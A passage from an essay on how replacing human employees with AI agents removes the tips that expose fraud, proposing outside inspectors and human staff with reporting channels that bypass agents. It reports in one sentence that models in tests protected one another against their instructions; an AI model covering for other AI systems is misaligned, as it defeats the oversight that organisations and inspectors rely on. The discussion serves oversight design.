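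The loss of human employees could matter more than any technical difficulty. A warehouse worker may notice that boxes are empty, and an accountant may wonder why a supplier has no telephone number. Tips now expose many frauds, and if agents did these jobs, somebody would have to design a replacement for them. Agents could be instructed to report suspicious behaviour directly to an outside inspector, but in tests models have already protected one another, contrary to their instructions. An organisation could also keep some people in ordinary jobs throughout the business, with enough access to notice when something is wrong and a way to report it that doesn't pass through the agents.
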